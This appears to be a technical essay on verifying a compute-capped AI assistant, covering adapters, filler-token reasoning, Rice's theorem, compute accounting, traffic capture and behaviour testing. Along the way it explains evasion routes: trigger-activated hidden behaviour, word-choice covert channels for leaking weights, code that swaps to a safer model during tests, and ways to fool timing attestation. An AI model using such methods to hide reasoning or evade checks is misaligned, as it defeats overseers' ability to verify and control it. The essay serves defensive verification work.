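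An operator can also leave the adapter separate, which makes it easier to switch between tasks. For a square matrix 8,192 numbers wide, a separate adapter of rank 16 adds about 0.4 percent to the arithmetic. Older methods inserted new layers, which the chip has to process in sequence. Hu and colleagues found that these layers made a single request to a small model take 21 to 30 percent longer, but slowed large batches by only 2 to 3 percent. A verifier who timed single requests might notice such layers, but a merged adapter adds no time.

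A model can behave as declared until a certain phrase or date appears in its input. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, relay a related concern that a sufficiently large model might pursue the intended objective in training and switch to another in use. The model uses the weights behind the undeclared behaviour to compute every token, including those of ordinary answers. If the behaviour is already present when the verifier measures the baseline, the baseline includes all the compute it needs.

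**New tools and data.** An operator can connect the same model to an email account, a payment system or a laboratory instrument. The model writes a command as text, and a program on another machine carries it out. Writing a 50-token command to transfer money takes the assistant 7 × 10¹² FLOP, the same as writing 50 tokens of small talk.

Tools add some tokens because the operator has to describe them to the model. Adding a 500-token description to every 1,000-token request would bring the assistant to its cap at full load. But if the serving software stored its results for the description and reused them, compute use would rise by only about 1 percent. It would still rise because each new token has to attend to the description.

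### Reasoning that doesn't appear in the output

A difficult new function may need more tokens, because models usually solve hard problems by writing out their reasoning before they answer. Whether it does depends on how much the model can work out without writing anything down.

Researchers have tested this by adding filler tokens, such as a row of dots, between the question and the answer. The dots contain no reasoning, but the model does a full pass of arithmetic for each one and can use the results when it answers. Early tests found no benefit for Claude 2 or GPT-3.5.

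Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) then showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use the dots. They trained a model with only 34 million parameters to decide whether any three items in a list of number groups add up to zero, ignoring carried tens. It answered perfectly with dots but failed without them, even after five times as much training. A model could solve the problem by adding one pair of items at each dot's position, then checking in a later layer for a third item that completes the sum. Learning to use the dots was difficult because the training data had to include written solutions whose steps could all run at once. Solutions in which each step depended on earlier ones did not teach the model to use them.

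Recent large models can use filler without special training. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table shows how often each answered correctly without writing out any reasoning.

| Task | Model | No filler | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a number to one recalled fact | DeepSeek V3 | 54 percent | 72 percent |
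| Add two recalled facts | Kimi K2 | 27 percent | 36 percent |
| Recall a name and find its last letter | DeepSeek V3 | 61 percent | 70 percent |
| Solve a system of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 percent | 61 percent |
| Solve a system of equations | Kimi K2 | 18 percent | 36 percent |

The column without filler matters most for a compute cap, because those answers needed no extra tokens. Filler tokens use as much compute as any others, so the counter would register them, but it would register the same amount for 25 dots as for 25 words of reasoning. Kimi K2.5, a newer model, could write its own filler when asked not to reason in words. When it did, writing 25 counting tokens raised its accuracy on the equations from 29 to 46 percent.

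Filler is not a general substitute for written reasoning. The gains grew with the length of the filler, then levelled off and fell. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved slightly on one task and not at all on addition. The tests measured only how well models answered the question they were given, so they don't show that a model can pursue a separate task while it writes an ordinary reply. Brauer and colleagues could also recover 82 to 94 percent of the intermediate values from the models' internal states, so the computation was not hidden from someone who could inspect those states.

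Other results also suggest that unwritten reasoning is still fragile. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) studied questions that take two steps, such as where the author of a book was born. Models that knew both facts still failed when the second step fell outside the range of their training examples. Pfau and colleagues also argue that, in theory, dots help with problems that a model can split into parts and solve in parallel, but don't let it solve problems that require a long chain of dependent steps. Written reasoning can solve those if it is long enough, because each new token can build on earlier results. A simple new function may therefore need no extra tokens, but one that depends on long chains of reasoning probably needs them.

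### What Rice's theorem adds

In 1951 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved a theorem about properties of what a program computes, such as whether it ever translates English into French. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no single procedure can take the code of any program and always decide correctly whether it has the property.

The proof in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no procedure can tell, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program is a translator. Take any program *P* and input *w*, and write a new program that first runs *P* on *w*, ignores the result, and then translates whatever text it receives. The new program is a translator only if *P* stops. The checker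 would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Running a program on known inputs gives its operation count, but no one can recover the code from that count. The count also can't show which functions the assistant has, and proving this doesn't require Rice's theorem. When the operator merges an adapter into the assistant's weights, the count stays the same, so any test based only on the count must give the same answer before and after the merge, even if the adapter added a function.

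Predicting how much computation a program needs has similar limits. *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (Asperti, 2008) extends the argument to classes of programs that compute the same function with similar amounts of computation. As a result, no general procedure can tell from a program's code whether the computation it needs grows only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A compute cap avoids this difficulty because the hardware counts the operations in an actual run instead of predicting them.

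Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure that works for every program, but a verifier may need to check only one model of known size. The theorem does not prevent a verifier from learning about a particular AI system. Melo and colleagues point out that a network with a fixed number of layers always finishes, and that a verifier could in principle test every input of a given length. This is impossible in practice because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ different inputs of 4,000 tokens.

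In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the closely related question of whether any input makes a transformer produce a certain output. They considered transformers that read a text and return one value. The question is undecidable for some idealised transformers with unlimited precision. It becomes decidable if the input has a maximum length, or if the model stores its numbers in a fixed number of bits, as real chips do. Even then, the worst cases are so hard that an exact automatic check is impractical, but methods that find only some hidden behaviours remain possible.

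Researchers also disagree about how far the theorem applies to AI. Melo and colleagues use it to argue that no one can decide whether an arbitrary AI system is aligned (does what its designers intended). Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, uses a different formal account of machines' traits and finds that Rice's theorem can't settle in general whether a machine has a given trait. The dispute makes little difference to a compute cap, because one pair of models with equal compute counts but different functions is enough to show that a test based on the count can fail.

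Melo and colleagues propose limiting an AI system in advance with a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. This makes the system's properties decidable in principle, though not necessarily in practice. A compute cap is similar but doesn't have the same effect, because its budget refills and the system can keep running indefinitely.

### What the cap still limits

A defender of the cap can reply that it was meant to limit how much the system can do, whatever its functions, and never to identify them. The table compares the assistant's two H200s at their cap with the same chips at full 16-bit speed. The figures are for chips doing nothing else and leave out attention and memory limits.

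| Quantity | At the cap | At full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens processed by the 70-billion-parameter model | 1,500 per second | 14,000 per second |
| Copies of an agent that each process 20 tokens per second | 75 | 700 |
| Attempts at a problem, using 2,000 tokens each | 2,700 per hour | 25,000 per hour |
| Training tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model | 430 million per day | 4.1 billion per day |

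These limits matter most for added functions that are harmful because of their scale. Training a capable new model takes far more tokens than the capped chips could process in a reasonable time. A spam campaign needs many messages, and finding software flaws by trial and error takes many attempts.

The number of copies can also affect a system's abilities. In *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026), having several agents work together raised scores on reasoning tasks by up to 46.7 percentage points. Only models that already reasoned well enough benefited, so a limit on copies would restrict a strong model more than a weak one. But a cap of 75 copies would still allow many agents to work together.

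Search depth is harder to limit. If a program considers ten options at each step and tries every combination, each further step multiplies the computation by ten. Slowing the chips from full speed to their cap, a factor of about 9.4, would therefore shorten the search by only about one step. A more selective search might lose more depth, because each additional step requires less computation.

The token limit also depends on the model. An operator who replaced the assistant with a 7-billion-parameter model could process up to 15,000 tokens per second under the same cap. For work that a small model does well enough, such as writing spam, the cap would allow ten times as much as the table shows.

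A compute cap high enough for the declared service could not prevent harm from a single act that takes less compute than an ordinary answer. At the capped rate, the assistant could write the 500-token poison instructions in a third of a second of computing time. Leaking a password or sending a dangerous command to machinery takes even fewer tokens.

### Reaching the cap without a new function

Reaching the cap also doesn't prove that a system has gained a function. The table pairs innocent causes with undeclared changes that could produce a similar count.

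| Innocent cause | Effect on computation | Undeclared change that could look similar |
|---|---|---|
| More customers | More tokens, with the same FLOP per token | Using the declared model for another purpose |
| Longer inputs | More tokens, and more FLOP per token | Running a larger model |
| Answers that fail to stop | More output tokens per request | Adding a long reasoning step |
| Loss of stored results after a restart | More FLOP for the same requests | Running a second workload |

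**Software faults.** A language model normally ends its answer by producing a special token, but it isn't guaranteed to produce one. If one request in 50 ran on for an extra 25,000 tokens, the assistant's average use at full load would rise by half and reach the cap. Melo and colleagues note that deployed systems prevent this by stopping the model after a fixed number of steps. But an agent program that calls the model repeatedly can restart it after each stop, so a fault in that program could keep the assistant at its cap for hours.

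The cap can also make a fault worse. Suppose a customer's program waits ten seconds for an answer and then sends its request again. If the assistant slows down at its cap, more requests take longer than ten seconds, and the chips may process each of them twice. The overload could then last much longer than the brief surge in demand that caused it. Cancelling abandoned requests would prevent this.

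If a model varies its computation from token to token, the subject of the text can affect its compute count. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (2026) compared two ways of choosing experts, one of which gave more computation to tokens that were harder for the model to predict. If users of such a model switched from small talk to harder material, its count could rise even though the number of tokens and the declared function stayed the same. A verifier would need to measure the model's baseline on the hardest text they expect.

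Changing the values a chip multiplies can raise its power draw without adding work, which is one more innocent reason a chip might exceed a cap based on power. Tao and colleagues note that in the A100 experiment by Bhalachandra and colleagues, random values drew more power than fixed ones, and the chip worked about 4 percent more slowly on them. In another study they cite, different values changed the power by almost 40 percent while the running time stayed the same to within microseconds. Ordinary changes in users' text would probably have a much smaller effect, but they could still push a chip already near its power limit over it.

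## Checking how the permitted compute was spent

The chat assistant's cap leaves room for a hidden model with 7 billion parameters to process 5,000 tokens per second when the service is busy, and 10,000 when it is half idle. A verifier can shrink this room by finding out what the chips did with the compute they used. One method is compute accounting, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out for sites that use thousands of AI chips for months. Applied to the assistant, it would work like this:

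1. The operator keeps a record of every request, including the prompt, the answer and the settings needed to repeat the computation. It sends the verifier a hash of each record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the record.
2. The verifier picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator supplies the records behind them.
3. A computer that both parties guard runs those requests again and compares the results. For training, it repeats the steps between two neighbouring checkpoints (saved copies of the model).
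4. The verifier adds up the operations in all the records and compares the total with what the chips did, or could have done.

There are several ways to make the last comparison. The verifier can count the hours the chips were running and work out how many of them the declared work explains:

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation).

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that an efficient operator would reach. The assistant's declared compute is about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. At 50 percent utilisation, which training runs commonly achieve, this would explain only 7 of the 48 chip-hours that its two chips provide each day. A service that mostly decodes uses far less of the chips' arithmetic capacity than that, so an honest operator would have to account for the other 41 chip-hours.

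The verifier can also estimate the operations from power readings, but a capped chip already counts them. If the signed count for one day is 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and the records add up to 1.2 × 10¹⁹, the operator has to explain the 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP missing from the records. If the verifier can match the two figures to within 5 percent of the declared work, a hidden 7-billion-parameter model could generate at most 500 tokens per second at full load, a tenth of what the cap alone allows. At half load the limit falls to 250, so quiet hours no longer create extra room for hidden work.

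*Verifying International Agreements on AI* puts the cost of storing the records at around 0.01 percent of the cost of running the model, or less. Because the records contain users' conversations, the operator might keep them for only a few days or let large customers store their own.

### Reruns that differ and work counted twice

Running the same request twice may give different answers, even when the operator is honest. The table lists the main causes and remedies from *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

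| Why a rerun can differ | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The software chooses words partly at random | Record the seed, the number that starts the random sequence |
| Some mixture-of-experts models route a token according to what else is in the batch | Rerun the whole batch |
| Rounding errors depend on the order of additions | Use integers, or fix the order |
| Two computers follow different rules for rounding or for numbers that grow too large | Use the same rules on both |
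| A hardware error changes a value | Repeat the computation |

Rounding takes the most work to control. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and a small difference in the sum can change which word the model chooses next.

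Using integers avoids rounding differences, but Cankaya argues in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that operators can keep their usual number formats. They would record the chip model, the exact weights, the software versions, how they split the model between chips, and the size of each batch. An emulator could then reproduce the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with 4 billion parameters but has not yet made the emulator efficient.

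An operator can also cheat with records that match perfectly when the verifier reruns the computations. Suppose ten customers send the assistant the same 4,000-token document. The chips process it once and reuse the stored result, but the operator declares ten full computations. The nine that never ran would have used 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, enough for the hidden model to process 360,000 tokens. To prevent this, the verifier can look for duplicates and count repeated work only where a sensible operator would have repeated it.

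The operator could also declare a model whose answers can be predicted with less compute than the model itself uses. The verifier can counter this by asking for the model's intermediate values as well as its answers. Code padded with calculations that the chips never performed is harder to detect, because the verifier has to work out which parts of the code matter.

An operator could also falsify a training record by joining pieces of two different runs, so that the record is false only at the join. Random reruns would probably miss the join, but running a low-compute test on every piece could find it. The operator could instead submit "training" code that copies in finished weights hidden in the data. Choosing the order of the data at random defeats any trick that needs a particular order. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments, and new attacks may get around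 them.

### How many records to check

Suppose a fraction *f* of the records is false. A record chosen at random is true with probability 1 − *f*, so *n* records chosen independently are all true with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1 percent of the assistant's records are false and the verifier checks 300 at random, it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record. The assistant handles about 86,400 requests a day, so 300 is one in every 288. Rerunning 300 average requests takes as much computation as five minutes of normal service. If only 0.1 percent of the records are false, the verifier has to check about 3,000 for the same chance.

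The number of checks needed depends on the fraction of records that are false, and hardly at all on the total number of records. A service a thousand times larger would still need 300 checks to catch a 1 percent rate, though that 1 percent would be a thousand times as much false work. Rare violations are easy to miss. If only one record in a day is false, 300 checks have a 0.35 percent chance of finding it.

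The calculation assumes that the operator commits to the records before learning which ones the verifier will choose, and that a rerun always exposes a false record. If reruns exposed only half of the false records, the 95 percent chance would fall to 78 percent. The calculation also treats all records alike, so an operator could put the false work into a few very long requests. The verifier can prevent this by making each record's chance of being chosen proportional to the computation it declares.

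The checks also have to pass honest records. If a technical fault spoiled one rerun in 10,000, then 300 checks a day would cause a false alarm about once a month. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on an investigation that attributes each failure to error or cheating, so that a cheat can't dismiss every failure as a technical fault.

An operator who doesn't want to hand over its records could instead supply zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its private data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on an A100 to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. One GPU could produce about 108 proofs a day at that rate. If they all passed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that no more than 2.7 percent of the work was false.

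### Capturing network traffic

Sampling the operator's records can't reveal a job that the operator left out of them. Accounting may show that compute is missing, but a small job can fall within the measurement error. If the job's results have to leave the site, however, they must pass through the network.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes placing a device on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the operator keeps the traffic itself. The verifier can later ask for the data behind any hash, and the operator has to show which declared work produced it. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the operator can confirm that the device sends the verifier only hashes.

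A cheating operator could still hide a message in the timing of packets or in spare fields of their headers. The device therefore releases packets on a fixed schedule and overwrites the spare fields with random numbers. The operator's and the verifier's equipment generate these numbers together, so neither party can choose them.

No one has yet tested the full design in hardware. It also leaves rerunning the work to a separate facility, and that step determines how much an operator can hide in the model's answers. If the verifier tolerates small rounding differences, the operator can encode about 0.1 bits in each output token through word choice, a channel that exact reruns would close. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a site with 200,000 GPUs could leak 40 million bits per second this way in the worst case, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The assistant could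 leak about 540 kilobytes a day if half of its tokens are output. At that rate, sending out a 35-megabyte adapter would take about two months.

Cankaya's working paper, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), adds the rerunning stage. The operator lists which hashes belong to which request. The operator, the verifier and a third party each have a computer they trust inside a sealed environment at the data centre. Each computer rebuilds the chosen request from the captured traffic, runs it again and checks whether the model is on an approved list. A verdict leaves the environment only if their results match.

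This design is still a draft. One unanswered question is how much of the traffic an operator can explain, because the same links carry remote logins, file transfers and management messages. Both designs also need physical security to rule out other ways of communicating, such as radio signals or signals on the power lines. The Oxford device limits what can leave the site but doesn't directly prevent hidden work, so a job could still succeed if it keeps its results inside the site or needs to send only a few bits.

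### Hashes of approved weights

Merging an adapter into the assistant's weights leaves its operation count unchanged but changes the hash of the weights. A verifier can therefore keep a list of hashes for approved models and have the hardware check each model against it at loading. An honest operator would need approval for a new hash after any change to the weights, including storing them in fewer bits.

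The hash has to come from the weights the chips use, because otherwise the operator could present the approved file while running another model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests using a protected environment on the chip to confirm that the same code and weights run during testing and in service. Rerunning sampled requests with the approved weights provides a second check.

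A matching hash doesn't show what the approved weights can do. The hash would still match if the verifier had approved a model with a hidden trigger phrase, or if the operator connected an approved model to new tools. Cankaya considers the secret use of approved models for banned purposes the hardest violation to detect. The proposed remedy is to have operators commit to the surrounding software as well as the weights, and to examine samples of the model's output.

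### Filling the spare capacity

A verifier can try to use up the chips' spare capacity instead of finding out what they did with it. An earlier version of this idea appears in timing-based software attestation, which checks a device without special security hardware.

In *SWATT* (2004), Seshadri, Perrig and colleagues described a version for small embedded devices. The verifier sends a random number, and the device uses it to read its memory in an unpredictable order and combine the contents into a checksum. The verifier calculates the right answer from the expected memory contents. An intruder who has changed part of the memory can keep a copy of the original contents and redirect reads to it, but has to check before every read whether to do so. Over many reads, these checks add a noticeable delay. *Pioneer* (2005) applied the idea to ordinary computers, with the checksum instructions arranged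 so that they kept the processor fully occupied and any instructions an attacker added would take extra time.

These methods work only if the verifier knows exactly how fast the hardware is, no one can write a faster checksum program, and the device gets no outside help. All three assumptions are doubtful for a modern GPU. If the operator found a way to run the test 5 percent faster than the verifier thought possible, the assistant's two H200s would have about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to spare, more than the cap's entire headroom at full load. Cankaya's list of ways to evade such tests includes sending the computation or the stored data to another machine, recreating the data on demand, and disabling the checker.

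With a compute cap, the verifier can count operations instead of measuring time. It would send the assistant enough filler, such as large matrix multiplications, to bring its compute use up to the cap, and reduce the filler when customers arrived. A hidden job would then push the count over the cap or leave some filler unfinished. At half load, the arithmetic alone would use about 73 watts.

The filler computation must not have shortcuts. One round of Strassen's method, for example, multiplies large matrices with about an eighth fewer multiplications, and an operator who used it could run a hidden job on the freed compute.

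The verifier can also fill spare memory with random data, as in the memory test by Monfared and colleagues. Cankaya suggests occasionally filling all of a machine's memory and storage to erase any hidden data. Filling the working memory would interrupt the service for tens of minutes, and filling the storage drives would interrupt it for hours. The operator might move the hidden data to a neighbouring server, which would add 1 to 2 microseconds to each answer. To Cankaya's knowledge, no one has shown that a timing probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from the other's.

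### Work moved to other chips

A complete account of the assistant's two GPUs would not cover a third that the operator never declared. The hidden 7-billion-parameter model needs only one suitable GPU, which the operator could buy or rent. Network capture helps only if the assistant passes requests to the machine with the third GPU, because then the traffic appears in the record and the declared model can't reproduce the answers.

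International agreements face the same problem on a larger scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which controls fail first as the computation needed for a violation shrinks. It concludes that monitoring known chips and tracking new ones remain workable much longer than finding hidden ones. Satellites can reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

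Public records also leave gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the sites of only 15 percent, although it searched only for large facilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can spread one training run over many sites.

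Tracking AI chips would make a large hidden site harder to supply, but a single consumer GPU could run the hidden model, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave consumer GPUs out of their analysis. Whistleblowers are also more useful against large projects, which involve hundreds of people, than against one engineer with a spare computer. A verifier who caps the assistant's compute can therefore check whether its declared chips are doing undeclared work, but can't rule out that the operator is running such work elsewhere.

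### Testing behaviour

The checks so far establish which computation ran and where. To learn what the assistant can do, the verifier has to give it tasks and examine the results. For example, the verifier could ask the assistant to write code for breaking into a computer, or offer it a payment tool and see whether it tries to use the tool. This can reveal a new function even if the operation count hasn't changed.

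But a test covers only the cases the verifier tries. The sampling formula applies here too, with *f* as the share of requests that trigger the undeclared behaviour. If 3,000 test requests resemble ordinary use and none triggers the behaviour, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one request in 1,000 does. A behaviour triggered by one request in a million would have only a 0.3 percent chance of appearing in the test. In service, the assistant would receive such a request about every twelve days.

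Testers can do better than chance by choosing inputs likely to cause trouble, but the operator can prepare for this too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes code that switches to a safer model whenever a question concerns safety, so tests have to use the same weights and software as the live service. Even then, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warned in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI systems was too immature to verify many important properties.

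A verifier can also examine real requests from the captured record. Cankaya proposes using language models to read a sample of these requests and judge whether the use was allowed. This could catch a function that someone is already using, even if no tester thought to try it. The models need protection against text written to mislead them, since the party under inspection may be able to put such text in the requests.
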